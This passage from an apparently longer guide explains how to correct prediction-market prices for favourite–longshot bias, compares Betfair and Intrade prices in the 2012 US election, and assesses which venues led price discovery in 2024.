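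A fair test of the venue's effect on the bias would compare prices for the same outcomes on both kinds of platform at the same moments, using midpoints corrected for fees. Researchers could measure the difference in bias without knowing the results. If a group of outsiders averages 12 cents on one platform and 10 cents on the other, the first overprices them by 2 cents more (or underprices them by 2 cents less), whoever wins. Researchers would need the results only to tell which platform is more accurate. They would have to choose the outsiders without favouring either platform's prices, for example by using each outsider's average price across the two.

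Even then, the two platforms would have different customers. To isolate the effect of a rule, a platform would have to change that rule in a random half of its markets, for example by introducing netting there.

### Correcting a price

A correction doesn't require knowing the cause of the bias. It requires a record of similar contracts that have already settled. The usual formula is

logit(probability) = a + b × logit(price)

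where logit(x) is the natural logarithm of x/(1 − x). If a is 0 and b is 1, the price needs no correction. A value of b above 1 moves every price away from 50%, which corrects a favourite–longshot bias, while a value below 1 moves it towards 50%. A negative a lowers every Yes price, as the contracts on named people and companies require.

Suppose a is 0 and b is 1.2. At a price of 10 cents, x/(1 − x) is 1/9, or 0.111. Raising that to the power of 1.2 gives 0.072, and dividing 0.072 by 1.072 gives a probability of 6.7%. By the same steps, a price of 90 cents becomes 93.3%.

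| Price | a = 0, b = 1.2 | a = −0.2, b = 1.2 | a = 0, b = 0.8 | a = 0, b = 1.83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 2.8% | 2.3% | 8.7% | 0.5% |
| 10 cents | 6.7% | 5.5% | 14.7% | 1.8% |
| 30 cents | 26.6% | 22.9% | 33.7% | 17.5% |
| 50 cents | 50.0% | 45.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 70 cents | 73.4% | 69.4% | 66.3% | 82.5% |
| 90 cents | 93.3% | 92.0% | 85.3% | 98.2% |
| 95 cents | 97.2% | 96.6% | 91.3% | 99.5% |

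To estimate a and b, an analyst collects settled contracts on the same topic and platform and takes one Yes price from each, at the same length of time before settlement. A statistics program then uses logistic regression to find the values that make the actual results most likely. The analyst tests these values on later contracts not used in the estimate. If only one of several outcomes can happen, their corrected probabilities also need rescaling to add up to 100%.

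Bürgi and colleagues fitted a straight line to all their Kalshi prices. At 5 and 95 cents, that line gives almost the same correction as *b* = 1.13 with *a* close to 0.

### Estimates by topic, time and trade size

Le estimated these values from 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts, up to the end of 2025. The data include 64.7 million trades on Kalshi, starting in July 2021, and 288.7 million on Polymarket, starting in March 2023. Le left out prices below 5 cents and above 95, so the estimates don't cover the cheapest contracts, on which Kalshi's buyers lost the most.

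These are some of the slopes (b) for Kalshi:

| Topic | Last hour | 12–24 hours before close | 2–7 days | 1 week to 1 month | Over 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
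| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

Politics also stood out on Polymarket, with an average slope of 1.45, compared with 1.06 for both sports and crypto. In Le's example, a political contract trades at 70 cents a week before it closes. A slope of 1.83 corrects that price to a probability of about 83%, assuming a is 0. Anyone using the slopes should also use Le's published estimates of a.

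In weather markets, the slope was below 1 near the end, so prices were too extreme. Le suspects that traders overreact to the latest forecast.

Bürgi and colleagues found the usual longshot bias in weather markets and no clear slope in politics. Their method of counting differs from Le's. They used at most one price per contract per day and kept the most extreme prices. In Le's table, a trade of 1,000 contracts counts 1,000 times as much as a trade of one.

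This weighting makes a large difference in politics. Counting each trade once lowers the slope for 2 to 7 days by 0.54, to about 1.29, which corrects the 70-cent contract to 75% instead of 83%. The slope was 1.19 for political trades of a single contract and 1.74 for those of more than 100 contracts. In sports, the corresponding slopes were 1.00 and 1.01.

The effect of trade size is uncertain. Averaged across the time bands, the gap in politics was 0.53, but the range is 0.12 to 1.80 after allowing for links between contracts on the same event. On Polymarket, the effect was not clearly different from zero. A midpoint has no trade size, so someone correcting one has no obvious reason to prefer the slope from large trades, and the smaller correction is safer.

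### When a correction makes the forecast worse

**Too few settled events.** If contracts priced at 10 cents win 6.7% of the time, a test at the usual 5% significance level needs nearly 600 unrelated events to have an 80% chance of detecting the error, and few kinds of election provide that many.

Millions of trades can depend on a handful of results. If a winning candidate's contract changes hands a million times at 62 cents, the data contain a million underpriced purchases from one election. When Le allowed for this correlation, the margins of error became about 50 times as large, as expected with a sample 2,500 times smaller. About half of the variation between Le's slopes then looked like noise. Polymarket's political slope reached 1.98 at 2 to 7 days before closing, which Le thinks probably reflects heavy trading around the 2024 election.

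A bias can disappear among favourites while it persists among longshots. The line that Bürgi and colleagues fitted to Kalshi's 2024 prices implies that a Yes contract at 95 cents won 97.8% of the time. The line for the first months of 2025 implies 95.1%, so correcting a 95-cent price with the 2024 line would have made it less accurate. At 5 cents, the implied win rates are almost the same, 3.4% for 2024 and 3.3% for 2025.

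A slope estimated in one market can give the wrong correction in another. For a sports contract at 10 cents, the political slope of 1.83 would give a probability of 1.8%, while the sports slope for the same period gives 9.2%. Betfair prices for a football match before kick-off are best left uncorrected. Le's model also predicted poorly on a topic that was not in the data used to fit it. Even "politics" may be too broad a category, since the slopes ranged from 1.19 to 4.02 for contracts on governors' races and from 0.54 to 1.64 for contracts on the Trump administration.

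A good correction may still improve a forecast only slightly. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) tested corrections on markets about whether people would achieve their own goals, using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 or 0). A correction estimated from markets that settled before 2025 improved the score on later ones only from 0.141 to 0.139, which could have been luck. Most of the error came from prices that didn't distinguish the successes from the failures. If two contracts each cost 30 cents and only one pays out, the formula gives them the same probability whatever the values of a and b.

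When there is little past data, it makes sense to apply only part of the estimated correction. Le did this with a statistical model that gives less weight to uncertain estimates, which reduced how far the slope for politics exceeded the average by about a third.

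## Comparing two price series on the same event: Betfair and Intrade in 2012

A correction for bias relies on similar contracts that have already settled. A second price on the same event can expose an error sooner, because at most one of two different prices can equal the true chance. But prices can also differ for reasons that have nothing to do with opinion, and it takes several steps to rule these out:

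1. Check that both contracts pay on the same facts.
2. Take both prices from the same moment.
3. Use prices at which someone could have traded: the buying price on the cheaper platform and the selling price on the dearer one.
4. Subtract the cost of making both trades.
5. Treat only what is left as a disagreement between the two markets.

The 2012 US presidential election is a good case for comparing two price series on the same event. Prices on Betfair and Intrade differed for months, and researchers traded on the gap and later studied every Intrade account in the market.

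### Whether the contracts pay on the same facts

In *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price in Prediction Markets*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) looked for matching contracts among 102,275 events on ten platforms, including Kalshi, Polymarket and PredictIt, up to August 2025. Their software discarded pairs that covered different subjects or did not overlap in time, then picked the 20 most similar descriptions for each market. A language model then compared the rules. About 6% of the events had an equivalent or logically related market on another platform. These were mostly prominent events that stayed open for weeks, while the median market lasted little more than a day.

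None of the ten platforms is a betting exchange. Gebele and Matthes left out Betfair because they mistakenly classed it with venues that copy odds set elsewhere, when Betfair's customers set its odds. They also left out sport, so their results describe gaps between prediction markets on other subjects.

Those gaps persisted. Among the 1,000 most traded sets of equivalent or related contracts from the seven platforms with good enough data, even the busiest typically stayed 2–4% away from consistent prices after costs. This figure only estimates what a trader could have earned, because for platforms with order books it uses the midpoint between bid and ask prices and subtracts a typical spread instead of the spread at the time.

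Contracts that look the same may depend on different facts. Kalshi's contracts on the highest temperature in New York use the weather station in Central Park, while Polymarket's use the one at LaGuardia Airport. If Central Park reached 84 degrees and LaGuardia 86, a bet on 85 or higher would lose on Kalshi and win on Polymarket. Both the software and the person checking its work missed the difference.

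In 2024, Polymarket's contract on Donald Trump paid out once the television networks had called the race, and Kalshi's paid out on the inauguration the following January. Gebele and Matthes treat a Yes on Polymarket and a No on Kalshi as certain to pay at least $1 together, since the networks would normally have called the race for anyone who took office. They concede in a footnote that both contracts would have lost if the networks had declared Trump the loser and he had taken office anyway.

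On October 4, 2012, Barack Obama stood at 66% on Intrade, 69% on the Iowa market and 73% on Betfair, according to *How to Make Money on the Presidential Prediction Markets* (Solman, 2012). But the Iowa contract paid on the popular vote, which a candidate can lose while winning the presidency, so the 3-point gap between Intrade and Iowa was not necessarily a disagreement about the same outcome.

If Obama won, the Democratic Party won too, but the party could win without him, so a contract on the party should cost at least as much as one on Obama. Rothschild and Pennock found that on September 18, 2011, the party was on offer at 49.1 cents on Intrade while someone was bidding 50.1 cents for Obama. The seemingly certain profit from buying the party contract and selling the Obama contract depended on Obama staying alive. If he had died, Intrade would probably have settled his contract at the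 previous night's price and left the party's contract open.

### When two platforms settle differently

Two operators may settle even carefully matched contracts differently. In February 2026, customers of Kalshi and Polymarket could bet on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform at the Super Bowl. She appeared briefly in the half-time show, dancing and mouthing the lyrics without a microphone. The law firm Steptoe's *It's Not on the House* reports that Polymarket decided she had performed and paid the holders of Yes, whereas Kalshi's rules excluded dancing without singing or playing an instrument, and it was unclear whether she had sung. Kalshi called the cameo ambiguous, as Cohen (2026) reported in *Prop bet chaos as Kalshi calls Cardi B's Super Bowl cameo*, and settled at the last traded prices of 26 cents for Yes and 74 cents for No.

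A trader who had bought Yes on Kalshi and No on Polymarket, expecting exactly one of them to pay $1, received 26 cents for the pair. A trader with the opposite positions received $1.74. Kalshi's payment did not depend on what each customer had paid, so someone who had bought No at 90 cents lost 16 cents. Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026) nevertheless describes Kalshi's decision as essentially giving refunds.

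Betfair had its own difficult settlement in January 2012, on one of the contracts that Rothschild and Pennock studied. On the night of the Iowa Republican caucuses, the party announced that Mitt Romney had beaten Rick Santorum by eight votes, but stressed that the count was not certified. Betfair paid out on Romney the next morning, according to PoliticalBetting's *Remember when Betfair settled a US election market too early* (2020). The certified count put Santorum ahead by 34 votes, 29,839 to 29,805, according to MPR News' *Iowa GOP won't declare a winner of state caucuses* (2012).

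Rothschild and Pennock judged the risk that matching contracts would pay differently to be close to zero. That seems fair for the presidential election, which had a clear winner, but too confident for the Iowa caucuses, where an exchange that paid on the first count would have paid different bettors from one that waited two weeks.

### Taking both prices at the same moment

Comparing prices recorded even a few hours apart can misstate the gap between the two exchanges. On the afternoon of October 3, before the first debate between Obama and Romney, Betfair's prices put Obama's chance of winning the election at about 80% and Intrade's put it at about 70%. Obama did badly in the debate that evening, and by the next day the figures were 73% and 66%. Comparing Betfair's price from before the debate with Intrade's from after it would give a gap of 14 points, although the real gap was about 10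 points before and 7 points after.

Time zones can cause the same mistake. Intrade recorded trades in Coordinated Universal Time, which was four hours ahead of New York until the clocks changed on November 4, and five hours ahead on election day, November 6. Subtracting four hours throughout would shift election-night trades from 9 p.m. to 10 p.m., and prices moved by more than 20 points that evening.

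It may also be wise to wait after big news before relying on prices. *When are prediction market prices most informative?* (2018) examined 952,141 Intrade trades between the 2008 and 2012 elections, and found that prices were least accurate in the hour after the polling company Gallup released a poll. In the following hour, more experienced traders arrived and prices became more accurate.

The evidence that the polls caused this is weak. The study fitted a line to results and prices, where a slope of 1 means no favourite–longshot bias and a higher slope means more of it. The slope was 1.37 in the hour after a release and 1.24 at other times. But it was already 1.33 or 1.34 in the two hours before the release, so most of the increase came before traders had seen the new poll. Many of the trades were also on the same few elections, so they provide far less independent evidence than the same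 number of unrelated trades would.

At busy moments there may be no current price to compare. Rothschild and Pennock found that just before the semifinal between Kansas and Ohio State, Betfair's customers withdrew every bid on either team to win the *final* and placed no new ones until the game was over. A last traded price from that period would have been hours old.

### What was left after costs

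The 2012 draft of *The Extent of Price Misalignment* reports prices for Romney contracts at 4 p.m. New York time on October 3. On Betfair, a trader could sell at 19.2 cents and buy at 19.6. On Intrade, a trader could sell at 29.8 cents and buy at 30.0. The midpoints were 10.5 cents apart, and a trader could capture 10.2 cents of this difference by buying on Betfair and selling on Intrade.

Betfair took up to 5% of winnings, with a lower rate for bigger customers. Intrade charged $5 a month and nothing per trade. For each $1 contract, a small trader's result in cents would have been:

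| | Romney wins | Obama wins |
|---|---|---|
| Romney bought at 19.6 on Betfair | +80.4 | −19.6 |
| Betfair's commission | −4.0 | 0 |
| Romney sold at 29.8 on Intrade | −70.2 | +29.8 |
| Total | +6.2 | +10.2 |

The trader had to put up 19.6 cents on Betfair and 70.2 cents on Intrade, or 89.8 cents in all. Over about five weeks, the trade returned 6.9% if Romney won and 11.4% if Obama won, before Intrade's monthly fee.

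Rothschild and Pennock estimate that such a trade costs about 3% for contracts priced near 50 cents and at most about 6%. The upper figure is a 5% commission plus about 1% for up to a year's lost interest. These figures err on the high side for fees. At 50 cents, the commission is 2.5 cents if the Betfair bet wins and nothing if it loses, or 1.25 cents on average. But the estimate leaves out exchange rates and the risk that an exchange fails to pay.

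Betfair's accounts were in pounds and Intrade's in dollars. If the pound had fallen by 5% before a Romney victory, the dollar due from Betfair would have been worth only 95 cents, leaving the trader with a gain of about 1 cent instead of 6. Large investors could insure against this cheaply, but small ones probably could not.

Overcoming Bias' *Was Intrade being manipulated over the last month?* (2012) puts the break-even point for these trades at a gap of about 3 points. The writer and some colleagues made the trades just before the election, and each made about $500 after fees.

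### How large the gap was and how long it lasted

Rothschild and Pennock followed ten contracts: Newt Gingrich, Romney and Santorum for the Republican nomination, Obama and Romney for president, and Romney in five early state contests. They found price gaps between the two exchanges in all ten. On all but two days of 2012, traders could sell an Obama contract on Betfair for more than the price of buying one on Intrade. Such gaps went back to March 2011.

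From August 14 to election day, the Betfair and Intrade prices of the Obama contracts were more than 5 points apart on 64 of 85 days. The gap peaked at over 23 points at 8:05 p.m. New York time on election night.

A trader who made the two bets in August had to wait almost three months for the money, but by election day the wait was only hours. If the wait had kept the gap open, the gap should have shrunk as the election approached. Instead it grew, even though trading was increasing.

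### Trading on the gap

A displayed price is only useful if someone will trade a reasonable amount at it. At 1:45 p.m. on August 16, the three lowest offers to sell Obama contracts on Intrade were for 120 at 56.9 cents, 4,944 at 57.0 and 210 at 57.1 (counting each contract as paying $1). On Betfair, customers were offering to back Obama with £7,630 at odds of 1.58. That was $11,935 at the day's exchange rate. Since each dollar staked would return $1.58 if Obama won, this was equivalent to a bid for 18,857 contracts at 63.3 cents.

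Buying all 5,274 of those Intrade contracts and selling the same number on Betfair would have required $4,942 and gained $332 before costs. Rothschild and Pennock calculated that taking every profitable offer on both exchanges would have earned between $1,000 and $5,000 in the autumn of 2012.

The researchers suspected that people were willing to trade more than the posted offers showed, because some traders and programs wait for a good offer without posting one. To test this, they bought and sold matching contracts on the two exchanges over eight days. Each day they randomly chose which of two pairs of contracts to trade and when, and they recorded the offers every two minutes. They started with a bid a tenth of a cent above the best existing one and raised it until they had bought what they wanted.

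The results supported their suspicion. On six of the eight occasions, Intrade had room for an order between the best bid and the best offer, and on four of those six they paid less than the displayed price. On two other occasions they bought more contracts than Intrade showed at the best price, and new offers replaced the old ones within minutes. They staked a total of $3,686 and earned about $235, or 6.38%, after fees over three months. The price gap between the two exchanges was no smaller after their trades.

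From this they estimated that one investor could have earned $150 to $200 a day, or $15,000 to $20,000 over the last few months of the campaign. The experiment confirms that the profit was real, but the larger estimate is less certain. The whole $3,686 was less than a third of the single best offer on Betfair in August, so unsurprisingly the trades did not move the prices. Nobody knows whether the offers would have kept reappearing for someone trading every day for 100 days.

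### Why traders did not close it

The profits were small for the money involved. Even a $20,000 profit would hardly interest a hedge fund, and small traders had trouble getting money into Intrade. According to the Overcoming Bias post, Intrade limited card deposits to $2,000 during a customer's first month and $5,000 after that. At 70 cents each, $2,000 bought about 2,850 Obama contracts, which would have earned at most $286 from a 10-cent gap. Americans could not use cards, and bank transfers took at least two days.

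Rothschild and Sethi's account records show that traders did correct inconsistent prices when it took little money. Their data identify each account by number but not its owner:

| Account | Main strategy | Transactions | Most money at risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sold all the candidates almost at once | 69,977 | $9,877 | +$61,871 |
| C | Rapid trades in all 22 contracts | 29,134 | $737 | +$11,921 |
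| D | Bet mostly on Obama | 1,207 | $2,099,441 | +$867,059 |
| B | Bet only on Romney or against Obama | 22,738 | $6,882,186 | −$6,882,186 |

Account A, which must have been run by a computer program, reversed more than half of its bets within the same millisecond. It could trade a lot with little money because Intrade netted positions in rival candidates against each other. Forty accounts that specialised in very fast trades like these made up 16% of the volume in the two main contracts.

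Neither exchange accepted a bet held on the other as collateral, so a trader had to put up 89.8 cents per contract for the October 3 trade, even though its two bets could not both lose. This explains why Intrade's prices for Obama and Romney stayed nearly consistent with each other while both differed from Betfair's.

The records also don't show what the same people did on Betfair. Account D's owner may also have been betting against Obama there. If so, the $867,059 overstates the owner's profit, because the Betfair bets would have lost. Account B can't have been one side of a trade like this across the two exchanges, because it was buying Romney on Intrade, where he was more expensive.

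**Intrade might have failed to pay.** This was a reasonable worry, since Intrade froze all its accounts in March 2013, though it eventually repaid everyone. But the October trade would have stopped being profitable only if the chance of losing everything held at Intrade was above about 12%. If Obama had a 75% chance of winning, the trade was worth about 9 cents on average after commission, and the average payout from Intrade was 75 cents. For a gap of 5 cents, a chance of about 5% would have been enough to remove the profit, and a cautious trader might have feared a risk of that size.

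Fear of default can explain why people avoided Intrade, but not why Romney's contract cost more there than on Betfair. That fear would have made both candidates' contracts on Intrade less attractive.

**The exchanges had different customers.** Betfair barred Americans, while Intrade advertised to them, so the two prices came largely from separate groups of people. If Intrade's customers thought more highly of Romney, his price would have been higher there. Betfair's price was public, and economists and newspapers wrote about the gap in October. But Intrade's traders could still disagree with Betfair's price, and most of them never changed sides in up to two years.

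Ordinary favourite–longshot bias could also explain the gap. With *a* set to 0, the usual correction formula gives a slope between 1.5 and 1.8 for Page and Clemen's results on Intrade's political contracts. This correction lowers Intrade's midpoint for Romney from 29.9% to between 17% and 22%, close to Betfair's 19.4%. It probably overcorrects, because Page and Clemen found a weaker bias near the end of a market.

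In the 2008 election, Intrade's prices were more favourable to John McCain than Betfair's until mid-October, when the difference collapsed. McCain and Romney were both Republicans and both ended up as underdogs, so the 2008 difference could be explained by either partisanship or a bias toward underdogs.

### The trader who bet on Romney

Rothschild and Pennock favor manipulation as the explanation. From October 23 to election day, the trader who lost $6.9 million (account B in the table) supplied 35% of the money that backed Romney on Intrade. The same bets would have cost 20–25% less on Betfair. Someone trading that much could presumably have used either exchange, so Rothschild and Pennock concluded that the trader wanted to make Romney's chances look better to the public rather than to make money on the contracts.

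This inference has a weakness. An American who simply believed in Romney couldn't legally use Betfair, however cheap its prices were.

Rothschild and Sethi have much better evidence that the trader moved the price on election night, whatever the motive. That afternoon, Intrade's order book contained bids for more than 40,000 Romney contracts (of $10 each) at 28 to 30 cents on the dollar, and offers of more than 35,000 Obama contracts at 70 to 71. A similar imbalance had appeared during Hurricane Sandy in late October. Posting such large orders while votes are coming in is risky, because anyone with more recent news can accept them.

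Between 7:30 and 9 p.m. the trader spent over $375,000, and Obama's price on Intrade stayed at about 70 cents while his price on Betfair rose. The record gap of 23 points came during those 90 minutes. When the trader stopped at 9 p.m., Intrade's price quickly rose to match Betfair's. About an hour later the trader returned with bids for Romney at much lower prices, and the gap opened again. This sequence is hard to explain without the trader.

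Traders betting against Account B had to put up far more money than it did. Account B bought or sold about 2.06 million contracts, which would pay $20.6 million in total. It put up $6.9 million of this, so the other side must have put up nearly $14 million. On election night, it would have taken over $100,000 just to buy all the Obama contracts offered at around 70 cents, and nobody could move new money to Intrade in time.

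The trader is a less convincing explanation for the gap in the summer. The account held nearly all its contracts to the end, for a median of only six days, so roughly half of its buying came in the last week of the campaign, when the gap had already been open for well over a year. Most likely, different customers (or the usual bias) created the gap, the difficulty of moving money kept it open, and one very large trader made it much wider at the end.

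### Which exchange moved first

Rothschild and Pennock also tested whether one exchange followed the other. They predicted each exchange's price from both exchanges' prices 12, 24 and 36 hours earlier, using 2,175 observations on their ten contracts. The best simple forecast of Intrade's price in 12 hours was its current price. The best simple forecast of Betfair's price was about 60% of Intrade's current price plus 40% of Betfair's. For example, if a candidate's contract traded at 40 cents on Intrade and 50 cents on Betfair, the Betfair price 12 hours later would on average be 44 cents.

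Intrade led Betfair during the primaries, perhaps because its American customers followed those contests more closely. Betfair appeared to lead in the general election. Even Intrade's earlier lead does not explain the gap between their prices, since traders on Betfair could see Intrade's price and match it within seconds.

A test of which exchange's price moves first doesn't show whether either price is accurate, because it compares the prices with each other and not with the results. Suppose a candidate's true chance is 30% and the prices on both exchanges imply 30%. An enthusiastic buyer pushes Intrade's price to 40%, and Betfair's customers push theirs to 36% because they assume the buyer knows something. Intrade has led Betfair, but both prices are now less accurate. A market can also lag because few people trade there overnight.

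Obama's victory does not show which price was right either. On October 3, Betfair's midpoint gave Romney a 19.4% chance and Intrade's gave him 29.9%. Both implied that he would probably lose, and his defeat was only 1.15 times as likely on Betfair's figures as on Intrade's (80.6/70.1). Someone who had thought the two prices equally likely to be right should then have given Betfair's only about a 53% chance of being the right one. It would take about 100 unrelated elections to distinguish a 19% chance from a 30% chance reliably.

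Rothschild and Pennock found that a simple average of two prices often does surprisingly well when it's unclear which is better. For October 3, the average gives Romney a 24.7% chance. Averaging is a poor choice when there is good reason to think one price is stuck. At 8:05 p.m. on election night, Obama was at about 70% on Intrade, where one trader was still buying Romney, and 93% on Betfair. The average would have given Obama 82%.

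## Nine venues on the 2024 US presidential election

Many more platforms took bets on the US presidency in 2024 than in 2012. Aktuğ and Torul collected the implied probability of a Trump victory on nine of them, at five-minute intervals from January to November, to find out which venue's price reflected new information first. The nine were Polymarket, Betfair, Kalshi and six bookmakers (Pinnacle, Bovada, BetOnline, William Hill, Unibet and Everygame).

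### What an information share is

All nine prices were for the same event, so none could drift away from the others for good. A venue's *information share* is the fraction of all lasting price changes that appears first on that venue. Suppose Trump's price is 50% on both Polymarket and Betfair. Polymarket's price rises to 54% and stays there, and Betfair's reaches 54% twenty minutes later. That change counts toward Polymarket's information share. If Polymarket's price had fallen back to 50% while Betfair's stayed at 50%, the rise would have been temporary and would not have counted.

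To calculate the shares, a statistical model estimates how each price adjusts when it differs from the others, and so how much of each unexpected move lasts. The model then squares the size of the lasting moves. If Polymarket's lasting moves are typically 2 points and Betfair's 1 point, and the moves are unrelated, the squares are 4 and 1, so the shares are 4/5 and 1/5.

When two prices move within the same five minutes, the model cannot show which moved first. Aktuğ and Torul therefore ranked the venues in every possible order, credited shared moves to the higher-ranked venue, and reported the midpoint between each venue's largest and smallest share.

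| Venue | January to November | October 4 to November 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 47.5% | 43.8% |
| Kalshi | Not included | 40.9% |
| Betfair | 37.1% | 5.7% |
| BetOnline | 11.0% | 0.2% |
| Bovada | 5.9% | 1.8% |
| Unibet | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| William Hill | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| Everygame | Not included | 4.8% |
| Pinnacle | Not included | 3.1% |

In the paper, Polymarket and Betfair account for nearly 85% of the total over the whole period. But the midpoints in that column add up to 108%, and scaling them to 100% gives a fairer figure of 78%. The bookmakers contributed little on either figure.

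A simpler count gives a similar result. On 45 occasions, several venues' prices jumped within half an hour of each other. Polymarket jumped first on about 22 of them, Betfair on 15 and BetOnline on 8. The exchanges usually moved before the bookmakers, but chance could easily explain the difference between Polymarket and Betfair.

The lead passed from Betfair and William Hill to Polymarket during the year. From May to July, Betfair and William Hill each had a share of 30–45%, and Polymarket had 5–10%. After the attempt to assassinate Trump on the evening of Saturday, July 13, Polymarket's customers could trade at once, before bookmakers had updated their odds. Polymarket's share rose to 30–45% between September and the election. Kalshi listed its first election contracts on October 4 and had almost caught up with Polymarket within a month.

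### Five minutes or one hour

The ranking also depends on how often one samples the prices. Aktuğ and Torul repeated the calculation for seven venues at longer intervals:

| Venue | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 42.9% | 27.8% | 19.2% | 11.9% |
| Betfair | 28.2% | 41.8% | 47.6% | 43.2% |
| Everygame | 20.8% | 17.5% | 23.0% | 37.6% |

Polymarket leads at five minutes and Betfair at one hour. The table puts Everygame, a small bookmaker, second at one hour, but the paper treats Everygame's share as an error. Everygame changed its odds in only 0.1% of the five-minute intervals. When it caught up with the other venues, it did so in one large jump, and squaring gives such jumps too much weight. Eight 1-point moves add up to 8 after squaring, but one 8-point move counts as 64.

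For this reason, the main January-to-November results exclude Everygame. The comparison of intervals still includes it, so the evidence for Betfair's lead at one hour comes from a calculation with a known fault.

### How uncertain the shares are

Aktuğ and Torul estimated the uncertainty by recalculating the shares on 500 reshuffled versions of the data. With seven venues, the 90% confidence intervals were 1.8% to 84.4% for Polymarket's share and 0% to 30.3% for Betfair's. For the final month, the intervals were 1.3% to 64.8% for Polymarket and 0.8% to 41.7% for Kalshi. These data can't establish that Polymarket led Kalshi, or even that it led at all. One of the paper's formal tests identifies Polymarket as the best venue, but that result is hard to reconcile with such wide intervals.

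The results also depend on which venues are included. Dropping William Hill, a bookmaker with a share of about 3%, cuts Polymarket's share from 42.9% to 7.8%. The calculation also requires a price from every venue at the same moment, so it could use only 16,460 intervals, fewer than one in five of those between January and election day.

A simulation in the paper raises doubts about Betfair's share too. Aktuğ and Torul created 1,000 artificial sets of prices in which every venue contributed equally, then made each price update only as often as it did in the real data. The method overstated Betfair's share by 48 percentage points. Betfair's price changed more often than any other, so a venue can apparently get a large share just by updating more often than its rivals. This conflicts with Aktuğ and Torul's interpretation that the error shifts credit towards venues with stale prices.

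The best-supported finding is that exchanges moved before bookmakers, since it appears in both the shares and the count of jumps. The evidence for how the exchanges rank against each other is much weaker.

### Whether Polymarket sets prices by formula

Aktuğ and Torul attribute the difference between the five-minute and one-hour results to how each venue sets its price. They treat Polymarket as an automated market maker, a program that uses a formula to update the price after every trade. Such a price reacts immediately, but a fairly small trade moves it a long way. Betfair's customers need time to post new offers, but those offers can absorb more money. On this account, Polymarket's price should lead over a few minutes and Betfair's over longer periods.

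Polymarket, by contrast, describes its exchange as a central limit order book. An operator matches customers' orders, and the blockchain records only the settlement. According to Polymarket's page on prices, every order is a limit order, in which the customer names the price. In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) took prices for the 2024 state races from Polymarket's order-book history, so the exchange was already using an order book that year.

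Aktuğ and Torul concede in a footnote that "AMM" is shorthand and that Polymarket also matches orders, but they maintain that an algorithm determines the price. Their data make this unlikely. Polymarket's price changed in only 1.1% of five-minute intervals, and Betfair's in 5.4%. If a formula had changed the price with every trade, a market with $3.6 billion of trading would have moved in nearly every interval. The recorded prices may have been rounded or out of date.

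Polymarket may still have moved first over short periods, but its trading system can't be the reason, because Betfair's is the same in the relevant respect. The lead could come from the two venues' different customers or from how the prices were recorded.

### How far apart the prices really were

The gap between the highest and lowest of the nine venues' prices at a given moment averaged 6.2 points, including the bookmakers' margins. If a bookmaker with an overround of 105% thinks each candidate has a 50% chance, its odds imply 52.5% for each, which is 2.5 points above the price on an exchange whose traders also put the chance at 50%. A single stale price also widens the gap, even when the other eight are close together.

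Crane and Strumpf removed the margins before comparing prices. From October 7 to election day, Polymarket gave Trump an average chance of 59.5%. Kalshi was 2.4 points lower, and Betfair and the bookmakers were one to two points lower. In roughly the same period, the highest and lowest prices that Aktuğ and Torul collected were 4.2 points apart on average. Both the 2.4-point and 4.2-point gaps are well below the gap of about 10 points between Betfair and Intrade in October 2012.

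The gap was wider on some days. On November 4, the day before the election, Polymarket had Trump at about 57% and Kalshi had him at 51%, according to Reuters figures in Observer-Reporter's *Can Prediction Market Odds Offer Better Political Insight Than Traditional Polls?*

PredictIt was further from the rest, with an average of 53%. Crane and Strumpf attribute this to its $850 cap, which kept profit-seeking traders from staking enough to set the price. A cap gives occasional traders more influence, and Kalshi's records, which the company supplied for the study, show how much that can matter. People who made a single trade put 73% of their money on Harris, and those who made two to ten trades split almost evenly. Those who made more than 5,000 trades accounted for 79% of the volume and put 64% of their money on Trump.

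PredictIt's traders also seem to have bet in line with their politics more than Kalshi's did. In PredictIt's 2016 market, registered Republicans placed 58% of their shares on Trump and registered Democrats placed 36%, though the sample was only 239 people. Among Kalshi's heavy traders in 2024, the side a trader took had no clear connection with the politics of the trader's home area.

### The study of 2,500 contracts

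*Prediction Markets?* (Clinton and Huang, 2025) covers over 2,500 contracts on the Iowa Electronic Markets, Kalshi, PredictIt and Polymarket in the last five weeks of the campaign. On the eve of the election, 93% of PredictIt's contracts predicted the outcome better than chance, against 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of Polymarket's.

A contract beats chance if its price is above 50 cents for an event that happens or below 50 cents for one that doesn't. This measure doesn't distinguish a price of 51 cents from one of 99 cents. It also gives a platform a lower score for listing difficult questions. Prices are perfectly calibrated if 60 of 100 contracts trading at 60 cents pay out, or if 95 of 100 trading at 95 cents do, but the share that beats chance is 60% in the first case and 95% in the second.

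The platforms listed different questions. *The perils of election prediction markets* (Good Authority, 2025) explains that Kalshi and especially Polymarket offered more contracts on things like the exact winning margin or whether a candidate would use a particular word in a speech. These niche contracts were the least accurate. Once Clinton and Huang allowed for the type of contract, Kalshi and Polymarket no longer differed significantly in accuracy, though PredictIt was still more accurate. PredictIt's lead is hard to interpret because questions of the same type can vary in difficulty, as the winner of California is much easier to predict than the winner of Pennsylvania.

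Kalshi objected to the measure. Its head of media relations, Jack Such, told DL News in *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* that calibration was the true test of accuracy, and that Kalshi was "almost perfectly accurate" by that test. Such is right that a 60% forecast isn't wrong just because the event doesn't happen. But "almost perfectly" is too generous, given the losses on Kalshi's low-priced contracts and Le's estimates for its political ones. Good calibration is also not enough to make forecasts useful. If a third of all contracts pay out, a platform that priced every one at 33 cents would be perfectly calibrated, but its prices wouldn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

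Clinton replied that the study was not really about accuracy. The more important finding, Clinton said, was that platforms priced the same contract differently and that their daily price changes were largely unrelated. Clinton thought traders were reacting more to movements within their own market than to political news.

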